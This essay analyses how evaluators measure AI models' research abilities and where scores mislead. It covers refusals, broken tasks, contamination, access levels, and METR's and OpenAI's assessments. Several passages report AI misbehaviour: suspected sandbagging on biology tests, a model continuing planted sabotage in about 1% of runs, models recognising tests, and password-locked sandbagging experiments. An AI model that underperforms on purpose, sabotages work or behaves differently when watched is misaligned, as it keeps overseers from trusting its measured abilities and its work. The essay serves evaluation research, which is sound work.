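OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that it sandbagged on biology tests. Its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Differences between the tests, or refusals, could also explain this, so it is fairly weak evidence of sandbagging. Mowshowitz describes the model's gain on OpenAI's version of the NanoGPT speedrun as a huge jump, so it was apparently not hiding all of its ability to do AI research.

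An agent could also answer questions correctly in a short test and still put little effort into a research problem that takes several days. The AI Security Institute came closer to testing this when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks in AI safety research and looked for sabotage, including deliberately poor work. It found no confirmed cases when the model started the work itself. When the model took over runs that already contained sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of them. The institute advises caution in interpreting these results because the model sometimes recognised the test and the scenarios were limited.

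Testing properly for sandbagging can take more time than an evaluator has. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Reusing an old test is much faster, but newer models may recognise it. Some of the best evidence of sandbagging comes from a model's reasoning, which ordinary API access may not include.

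### Refusals

Counting a refusal as a failure makes a capability score too low if the model could have done the task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed, 45 fail and 15 end in a refusal. Counting the refusals as failures gives a score of 40%. Counting them as successes gives 55%, the highest score the model could have got without refusing. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some biology tests of GPT-6 Astra to get a conservative upper bound. Leaving the refusals out gives 47%, but this is misleading if the model refuses harder tasks more often.

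A program can quickly find explicit refusals, but it is harder to detect when a model accepts a task and holds back part of the answer. The best remedy is to repeat the affected tasks on a version of the model without safeguards, though that version may also differ from the released one in other ways.

AI research involves fewer obviously dangerous requests than biology or cyberattacks, so models probably refuse less often. The AI Security Institute found no refusals when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on AI safety research. But developers can deliberately restrict a model's help with AI research, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude Fable 5. A low score for a restricted model may accurately reflect what customers can do with the public version but greatly understate what the developer's own researchers can do with an unrestricted one.

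### Broken tasks

A broken task can make the score too low or too high. Even a perfect agent fails if a necessary file is missing or the scorer requires a detail that isn't in the instructions. If the answer was accidentally left in a file the agent can read, a weak agent may succeed.

The surest way to check that a task works is for a skilled person to complete it. METR does this for most of its tasks because it needs to know how long they take people. Checking an eight-hour task this way takes at least a working day, but evaluators can do it before they get access to the model. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times, so it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

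Some faults, like the grading errors in CORE-Bench, appear only once a strong model attempts the task. METR says it often has to restart runs because the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks need fixing. If testers discover on the third day of a four-day testing period that a 48-hour task is broken, they have no time for another full attempt.

Fixing broken tasks can bias the score upward. An evaluator who investigates only surprising failures will find the faults that make the score too low and miss those that make it too high. The evaluator could avoid this by checking a random sample of successes as carefully as the failures.

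### Answers seen in training

If a model has seen a task's solution in training, or finds it online during the test, its score is likely to overstate its ability. Evaluators call this contamination. The risk is high on the NanoGPT speedrun because the code for past records is public. A model that proposes a known improvement may be reproducing it from its training data, even if it presents the idea as the result of its own experiments.

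OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work. If the model correctly gives a file name or number that the instructions do not contain, it has probably seen the task. This check takes minutes per task, but a model that reproduces no details may still have learned the main idea from a paper.

For open-ended research, checking for contamination takes longer because someone who knows the field has to compare the agent's ideas with earlier work and decide which are new. Using unpublished questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did, avoids much of this work. But a question stops being suitable once its answer is public and later models may have trained on it, so evaluators have to keep finding new ones. When METR runs open models on its private tasks through outside providers, it uses only providers that agree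 not to retain any data.

### The wrong checkpoint

A score from an early checkpoint can overstate or understate the released model's ability, because more training usually improves a model but can also make it refuse more often or change how well it works with a particular scaffold. For GPT-5.5, Apollo tested what OpenAI calls "a representative checkpoint of the final model", so the results apply to the released model only if that description is accurate.

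The setup around the tested model can also differ from that of the released version. The AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and OpenAI made several changes. But the institute then received a version with a configuration error, so it could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

An evaluator can check for changes by repeating some of the tasks on the final checkpoint. Large changes are fairly easy to detect. If the success rate rises from 35% to 65%, about 40 independent attempts with each version would reveal the difference four times out of five, at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% equally reliably would take nearly 400 attempts with each. An evaluator who receives the final checkpoint two days before the release therefore has time to rule out a large change on short tasks, but not a moderate one on tasks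 that take days.

### One success in five

An evaluator who runs a task several times may report the best result. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of reproducing a difficult experiment, and each attempt is independent. The formula for parallel attempts then gives:

chance of at least one success in five = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The evaluator will thus probably see a success, even though the agent fails four times out of five. If the scorer is correct, this success proves that the agent can do the task, but it gives little information about how reliably. With one success in five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 72%.

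Whether reliability matters depends on how people would use the agent. If they can easily recognise a correct result, they can run the agent five times and keep any result that works. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. Kirgis and colleagues allowed an API budget of $3,000 per attempt. At that price, a 20% success rate means an average of $15,000 per success, plus the cost of checking the failures. An AI company might be willing to pay that for a valuable result.

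The relative advantage of five attempts over one grows when a project has several steps. If each of three steps has a 20% chance of success and the agent gets one attempt at each, it has a less than 1% chance of completing the project. With five attempts per step and a perfect way to recognise success, its chance rises to about 30%. But researchers often can't tell whether a step succeeded until much later, so the agent may not reach 30% in practice.

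Repeated runs can also show which tasks an agent does reliably. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Reporting the best of several runs would overstate its reliability only on the tasks with mixed results. An evaluator with time for only one run per task cannot tell which tasks those are.

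### Why haste can raise errors in both directions

The evaluator can often leave test runs going overnight, but staff have to read the transcripts during working hours. In a ten-day test, an extra round of runs near the end adds transcripts when little time is left to read them. Automatic review can help, but staff still have to settle the doubtful cases and check that the automatic reviewer isn't missing much.

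Suppose the scorer passes 50 of 100 attempts at our training-program task. Ten of these successes come from cheating. Fifteen of the 50 failures are spurious, and eight of those would succeed after a fix. If staff reviewed every attempt, they would report 48%. If they have time to check only the successes, they remove the ten false ones and report 40%. If they check only the failures, they fix and rerun the spurious ones and report 58%.

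In this example, doing no review gives 50%, which is closer to the correct score than either partial review, but only because the two kinds of error happen to be about the same size. With 20 false successes instead of ten, the unreviewed score would still be 50%, but the correct score would be 38%. The evaluator cannot know which case applies without reading both the successes and the failures, and reading all 100 transcripts at half an hour each would take 50 hours.

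## What can API access not show, however long it lasts?

An agent that gives up on our training-program task after two hours may have run out of ideas or may be holding back, or a safeguard may have blocked part of its work. The transcript can look much the same in all three cases, and more weeks of API access would only produce more such transcripts. An evaluator may need a different kind of access to tell the cases apart. No amount of access to the model can answer questions that aren't about that model alone, such as how fast research is going at the company that built it.

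Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model by depth. With black-box access, the evaluator can send text and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the calculations behind a reply and the ability to train the model further. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of those calculations.

### What the model's text can reveal

With plain API access, an evaluator can measure what an agent achieves with a given scaffold and budget. This access is also fairly safe for the developer, because the model never leaves the developer's servers. But the result depends on which prompts and scaffolds the evaluator happens to try.

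Some developers also give evaluators a version trained without refusals, often called a helpful-only model, or switch off the separate programs (classifiers) that block dangerous requests and answers. The evaluator can then distinguish what the model can't do from what it declines to do. This matters for research ability when a developer has restricted the public version's help with AI research, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude Fable 5. The main risk is that a dishonest evaluator could misuse the access, for example by asking a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

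The model's raw reasoning shows whether an agent rejected the decisive experiment or never thought of it. An agent that rejected the experiment as too expensive may only need a larger budget. Raw reasoning can also expose some sandbagging. Developers have a commercial reason to keep this reasoning private, because a rival could train its own model on it.

All of this still counts as black-box access. One of the simplest grey-box additions is log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the right experiment from a list. An evaluator who asks 20 times will usually get between two and ten right answers. If the model answers without reasoning first, the log-probabilities give the 30% directly.

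Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to log-probabilities could partly make up for a short testing window. It would help little with long research attempts, because thousands of different sequences of steps could lead to success and nobody can add up all their probabilities. Log-probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and design.

### Training a model to show what it can do

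Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on chosen examples, changing its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce similar work. It can therefore change a habit that prompts, which leave the weights as they are, have failed to change. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, for instance, the agents kept adding caveats to papers that their reviewers had rejected. An evaluator could fine-tune the model on a few dozen records of researchers who dropped a failing approach and started again, then give it new questions. If the agent now started again when it should, habit explained at least part of the earlier failure.

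This reasoning depends on using only a little training. A few examples can hardly teach a whole skill, so if they raise the score sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether fine-tuning can recover a model's hidden abilities. They trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the abilities fully without the password, and training on one hidden skill could also unlock others. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning, which rewards better attempts, still often worked. But they warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good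 demonstrations.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues hid skills in models using a method designed to resist elicitation. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a coding task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of models built to underperform. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so a jump after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The higher score is useful either way to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do.

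These experiments mostly used short tasks with known answers. Good demonstrations of week-long research projects are scarce, and if the model is already better than the available researchers at some step, training it to copy them could make it worse. Rewarding successful attempts avoids this problem but takes many attempts, each possibly lasting days. In ten business days, an evaluator might correct one bad habit but probably couldn't train a model for open-ended research and test it again.

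Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and an evaluator's training examples could help others do the same if they leaked. The developer can fine-tune its own model at any time, so a claim about what the developer could achieve with the model should allow for fine-tuning, even if the outside evaluator could not try it. The elicitation gap for that claim may be large.

### Looking at the calculations inside

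Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator can train a simple program, called a probe, to detect patterns in them, such as one that tends to appear when the model gives an answer it has reason to treat as false. If that pattern appeared while an agent was doing poor research, the evaluator would have grounds to distrust the low score. Gradients show how small changes to the model or its input would change the output, so evaluators can use them to search systematically for hidden behaviour.

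White-box methods can uncover dangerous abilities that testing with text misses entirely, according to Charnock and colleagues. The evidence comes from models with public weights, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with white-box access. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, a team that could use the models' internals still couldn't consistently tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. A deception probe would also reveal nothing about an agent that tried its best but had no good ideas.

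White-box access carries the greatest security risk because activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by letting evaluators work only on the company's premises or through a restricted API.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the depth of model access with the information and time an evaluator gets, which gives three access levels:

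| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version and raw reasoning | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
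| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and more flexible fine-tuning | Full internal test reports and the design of the developer's scaffold | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

They think developers could provide AL2 now without much added security risk. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for only ten business days, which is too short even for AL1, whatever the quality of the access.

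Evaluators usually need more time to make use of deeper access, so it does not simply replace time. If a company handed over hundreds of pages about a model's training and tests, an evaluator with only a week to read them and test the model could make little use of them.

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for judging a model's dangerous abilities, so even AL3 leaves out most of the internal records needed to judge the pace of a company's research. METR saw many such records at Anthropic.

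### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so the project took roughly half a year of one person's work.

The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It needed this mixture because each kind of evidence helps test a different explanation for faster progress. Benchmark scores can show that models are improving faster, but a company could achieve that by using more chips or hiring more researchers, so the evaluator has to check computing power and headcount before crediting AI.

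*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even with its access, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

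The main measurement behind this is the 1.9-fold growth in benchmark scores. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared two rates:

acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before

If the index had risen by ten points a year before and 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

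An unusually slow early period raises this ratio just as a fast recent one does. If the earlier rate should have been 13 points a year instead of ten, the recent rate of 19 points would mean an acceleration of just under 1.5. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz suggests that part of the change in Anthropic's trend could come from catching up with OpenAI, which used to lead on Epoch AI's index.

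METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The estimate could also be too high, because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress may be faster than in research that calls for judgement.

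Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. An evaluator with API access to Opus 5.5 could have tested it for a year without learning how any of these models scored.

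### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, while other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's standard is a sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI, which is stricter than a doubling from all causes. If the pace is now twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). On this reading, METR's central estimate falls short of the standard. But the old pace presumably already included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. The 80% is also a judgement, since nobody has tested how fast Anthropic would progress without AI for a few months.

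Staff estimates are a poor substitute for that experiment. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and doing parts of each employee's work faster does not make the whole company 12 times as fast.

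METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

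### Comparing the assessment with the September test

METR published its summary of the Opus 5.5 test nearly six weeks after the assessment at Anthropic began, so the two projects overlapped. They differed in almost everything else:

| | September test | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 business days of API access | 11 weeks |
| Models | Claude Opus 5.5, compared with Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's released and unreleased models |
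| Main question | How well does the model do long, difficult tasks? | Has research at Anthropic accelerated, and is AI the cause? |
| Evidence | Task results and transcripts | Company data and interviews |
| Main finding | Moderate gains, and full automation of AI research unlikely | Progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before |

The difference between the September findings and the later ones doesn't measure the effect of more time. To measure that, METR would have had to test the same model on the same tasks for ten days and then for eleven weeks. Some of the evidence also dates from after the September test.

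The findings are compatible, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. But even a good score on research tasks doesn't measure how much a company gains from the model.

A simple calculation illustrates why. Let w be the share of a project's time that researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, and suppose that AI makes the rest of the work s times as fast. Then:

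speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

A model that makes everything except waiting three times as fast would speed up projects by different amounts at different companies. At a company with few chips, where waiting took half of a project's time, projects would go 1.5 times as fast. At one with plenty of chips, where waiting took a tenth, they would go 2.5 times as fast. The model would get the same score in an API test at either company. Its effect would also depend on how well the staff used it and how much of its work they had to check.

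A task score can still limit estimates of how much a model might speed up research. A model that fails at every kind of work researchers do can hardly double their pace.

### Better evidence that fewer people can check

The case for deeper access is strong where the public account omits something important. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

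Access also seems to have changed METR's mind. According to Mowshowitz, its team did not expect to find a substantial speed-up. METR had reason to expect less acceleration, because research tends to give diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power. This makes the company's records a stronger argument for deeper access than if they had confirmed what METR already believed.

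But METR's reasoning is mostly hidden from the public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not publish the evidence. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read the same records differently. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's own team.

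In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods, but a less convincing one for withholding a bare estimate of the speed-up, which gives a competitor much less to copy. Outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted material was technical methods and how much was estimates.

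METR also depended on Anthropic for its evidence. The company decided what to share, and the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did analysis and gave feedback on it. They probably understood the data better than anyone else, so their help made serious mistakes less likely. It also gave the company a chance to influence how METR understood the data, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had an interest in how the results looked, although it isn't obvious which result would have suited it best, since fast progress may attract investors but also draws attention to the risks.

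METR is funded by donations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs access. The arrangement that began in October, under which six METR employees work with Anthropic's internal tools, has the same weakness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. API tests are easier to repeat. Once a model is public, another group can run similar tasks and compare results, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment without the company's permission.

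### OpenAI's judgement of its own model

A developer testing its own model has more access than outside testers but is less independent. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets this threshold. The company found that GPT-6.2 Sol, assessed at the same time, does not.

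OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes five tests:

- *Internal Research Debugging* gives the model code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and asks for the cause.
- *KernelGen 1P* asks for a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip.
- *NanoGPT* asks the model to reduce the time needed to train a small language model.
- *PostTrainBench Lite* asks it to improve an already trained language model with a fixed amount of time and computing power.
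- *MLE-Bench Revised* asks it to build models from competition data that make accurate predictions.

These tests measure performance on defined tasks, while the threshold, as OpenAI worded it in 2025, concerns the effect on people's work. That effect had to be equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. If that wording still applies, OpenAI needed more than the five scores to reach its conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a good picture alone, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

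This result meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, so the company had reason not to announce it lightly. That makes the finding more credible than a claim that the model was safely below the threshold would have been. However, it doesn't confirm METR's estimate for Anthropic, because it concerns another company's model and doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

Outside evaluators could run versions of the last three tests through an API. The debugging test needs OpenAI's records of its failed experiments, and KernelGen 1P needs its chip, so an evaluator could not repeat either without the company's help, even after the model's release.

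## How do evaluators estimate what they missed, and how do they report it?

After its access ends, an evaluator can still learn something about what a model might have done by working out which of the model's failures were spurious. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines give a procedure for this, starting with basic elicitation. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and continue when a task outgrows its context window. If the evaluator has several scaffolds or versions of the model, it uses the highest-scoring one. A new model should also follow instructions and use tools at least as well as older ones. If it doesn't, the setup is probably at fault.

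The evaluator then sorts the failures on its practice tasks into spurious and real ones. Under the guidelines, a bad habit is a spurious failure if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if it consistently errs in the same direction. Always giving up too early is one example. But if an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will need, that is a real weakness, because no single reminder would correct both errors.

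Finally, the evaluator makes targeted fixes and runs the practice tasks again. It has to fix every spurious failure it finds, but METR allows it to stop after dealing with the five most important causes of failure, even if new ones are appearing. Although this keeps the work manageable, an evaluator can follow the guidelines fully and still stop while the score is rising.

Some patterns in the results suggest the procedure has gone wrong. If the agent often fails even easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If it scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task, it may be crashing in some attempts, or the instructions may have two reasonable readings. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known, or on a password-locked model, where the evaluator knows which ability is hidden and can see how much of it the procedure recovers.

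### GPT-4o and o1-preview

METR tried much of this method on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. An agent with a simple scaffold made ten attempts at each of 77 tasks, and reviewers identified the most important mistake in 152 of the failed attempts. They judged 78 of these mistakes (51%) to be spurious and 68 (45%) to be real. The other six needed a fix that might help on one task and hurt on another.

METR then tested whether it could turn some of the spurious failures into successes. It chose ten attempts in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each attempt to that point, had the model propose several next steps, and continued with the first one that did not contain the mistake. Four of the ten attempts then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent kept repeating the same action until it ran out of tokens.

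With only ten attempts, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and METR had deliberately picked a kind of mistake that was easy to patch. The staff may also have been doing part of the agent's thinking. A scaffold could perhaps do the same job without a person, since GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the unsupported step in all 20 cases it was shown. But those cases did not test whether it would leave sound steps alone, which a useful filter must also do.

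A month later, METR reported on o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. METR had only six days with o1-preview. It found that neither model outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. The models seemed good at reasoning and planning. A small amount of work on the scaffold had improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

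The last two observations matter most. A few days of work had brought a large gain, and the remaining failures did not look hard to fix, as they should have if that work had reached a real limit. METR therefore had good reason to expect that more work would raise the score again, but no good way to tell by how much.

### Counting fixable failures

METR's guidelines let an evaluator respond to a spurious failure in the final test by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the mistake and continuing from there, or counting the attempt as a success. The last option is the quickest, but it can overstate the model's ability because an agent that gets past one mistake may make another.

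Suppose an agent solves 35 of 100 tasks, and about 33 of its 65 failures are spurious, the same proportion as for GPT-4o. If the evaluator counts those 33 as failures, the score is 35%. If it counts them as successes, the score is 68%. If it fixes the problems and reruns those tasks, and 40% succeed as in METR's experiment, the score is 48%. In this example, counting the spurious failures as successes produces a larger error than counting them as failures.

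The guidelines warn evaluators specifically against using their discretion over reruns to lower a score. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, because missing one may do more harm than overestimating it. But an overestimate might also lead a developer to restrict a model that poses little risk, or lead the public to think that AI can already do the work of AI researchers.

An evaluator with little time left could rerun a random sample of the spurious failures and apply the sample's success rate to the rest. That would avoid the bias, but the estimate would be rough. If four of ten reruns succeeded, the score in the example could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 59%.

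Evaluators can also add a safety margin based on earlier models. METR's *Resources* describes research on how much post-training enhancements improve performance, which METR uses to roughly predict what a model could do with more elicitation. For example, if enhancements had raised earlier models' scores by 15 points, the evaluator would add 15 points to the new model's score. METR says its estimate of the gains might be too high, because it may have chosen tasks of just the right difficulty for the agents it was improving. But it thinks better elicitation could probably achieve significantly more, especially with access to the model's weights.

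A margin estimated from one model may not suit another, and even its direction may be wrong. When the HAL team switched from its own scaffold to Claude Code on CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 lost nine.

### What can five failures in a row rule out?

Suppose the agent fails our training-program task five times out of five. If p is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, then:

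chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)^n

With a true success rate of 20%, the agent would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the result hardly counts against 20%. With a rate of 45%, it would do so only about 5% of the time. By convention, 45% is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. For any number of attempts without a success:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true success rate |
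|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

METR gave GPT-4o ten attempts per task, so the agent's true success rate on a task it never solved could be as high as 26%. With the six attempts per task that METR now uses for time horizons, the limit is 39%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 attempts, which is feasible for a one-hour task but not for a six-day task, unless the evaluator can run dozens of agents at once.

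Repeating the same tasks also adds less information than the number of attempts suggests. Suppose the agent fails ten different tasks ten times each. Counting all 100 failures in the formula gives an upper limit of 3%. But if an agent that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, as on AutoformBench, the evaluator has little more than ten results' worth of evidence, and the limit on the share of similar tasks the agent could solve is closer to 26%.

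These limits allow only for chance, not for unsuitable tasks or untried setups. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

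### Ways to report an incomplete result

A lower bound on a model's ability is the easiest claim to defend. If an agent has completed a task without cheating, a later tester with a better scaffold can add to that result but can't overturn it. A lower bound helps evaluators decide whether a model already needs stronger safeguards, but is much less useful for deciding whether the model can safely do without them, because that depends on how much more the model could do.

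If a result depends heavily on one disputed assumption, the evaluator can report the result under each version of that assumption, as METR did with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can then see how uncertain the measurement is, but some may quote only the figure they prefer.

An evaluator can also report performance at a stated budget. OpenAI recommends this when a larger budget still improves the score, as it did in the AI Security Institute's cyberattack exercises. "The agent solved 40% of the tasks with $300 per attempt" remains true even if the agent would solve 60% with $3,000. A company with more money can also see from the stated budget that the figure may be too low for its purposes.

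Evaluators can draw some conclusions about a model's risk without an upper bound on its capabilities by comparing it with another model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. According to the report, if the new model is broadly weaker, it can be presumed to pose acceptable risk as well. The report recommends varying the prompts over several runs and checking whether low scores come from refusals or sandbagging.

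METR's conclusions about o1-preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 all rest partly on comparisons with other models. These comparisons can mislead if elicitation is better for one model than for the other. Evaluators have usually had longer to adapt their scaffolds to the older model, so a new model can seem no better than its predecessor because evaluators haven't yet learned how to use it. This was a serious possibility with o1-preview, whose performance rose a lot after a little work on the scaffold.

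METR described its evaluations of GPT-4o, o1-preview and Opus 5.5 as preliminary. Readers can infer from this that the conclusions could change, but not which ones or in which direction. METR's account of its GPT-4o evaluation was more helpful because it listed the weak points. METR had done limited elicitation, although it knew of no simple change it could have made within a few hours to improve performance substantially. Some of the tasks were "quite 'toy'", and at most two people had attempted each task to measure how long it took.

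### When Apollo declined to judge

An evaluator can also decide that its evidence does not support any conclusion. Apollo Research, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 "at this stage" because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop, according to the system card passage that miclchen quotes.

Apollo was testing Opus 4.6's alignment, not its research ability, and the main obstacle was that the model too readily recognised when it was being tested. When a model can do this, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. If Apollo had reported that it found no serious problems, the statement might have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean that there were none.

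The drawback is that Anthropic released the model anyway, and without a verdict from Apollo, readers had to rely more on the developer's own comprehensive alignment assessment in the system card (Anthropic, 2026). An evaluator that declines to judge can reduce this problem by explaining what it tried, why the results were inconclusive and how long a proper test would take. A developer or regulator would then know what it was giving up by not waiting.

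### Matching the claim to the test

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, from May 2026, asks evaluators to state which kind of claim they are making, because each kind calls for a different setup and different evidence:

| Claim | Suitable setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | The scaffold, tools, cost and time, and why this setup is a fair test of the claim |
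| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
| A model's safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack within a defined budget | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

The playbook also says what evaluators should disclose about tests of agents:

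- the claim, and enough about the tasks to show what skills they require
- the model, its reasoning setting, its scaffold and tools, and any safeguards
- the budget, including the number of attempts and the time and money allowed
- how the evaluator tried to draw out the model's ability
- how it checked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, sandbagging and awareness of being tested, and how any confirmed cases changed the score

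The last item is easy to neglect because the checks often find little. But a team that read every successful transcript has much better grounds for reporting "we found no reward hacking" than one that searched them for a few keywords. OpenAI's advice is sensible, and its claim that avoidable under-elicitation is a "measurement failure" is correct for the first kind of claim in the table. But OpenAI has a stake in the results, and evaluators who follow its advice will tend to report higher scores for its models.

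### What academic papers leave out

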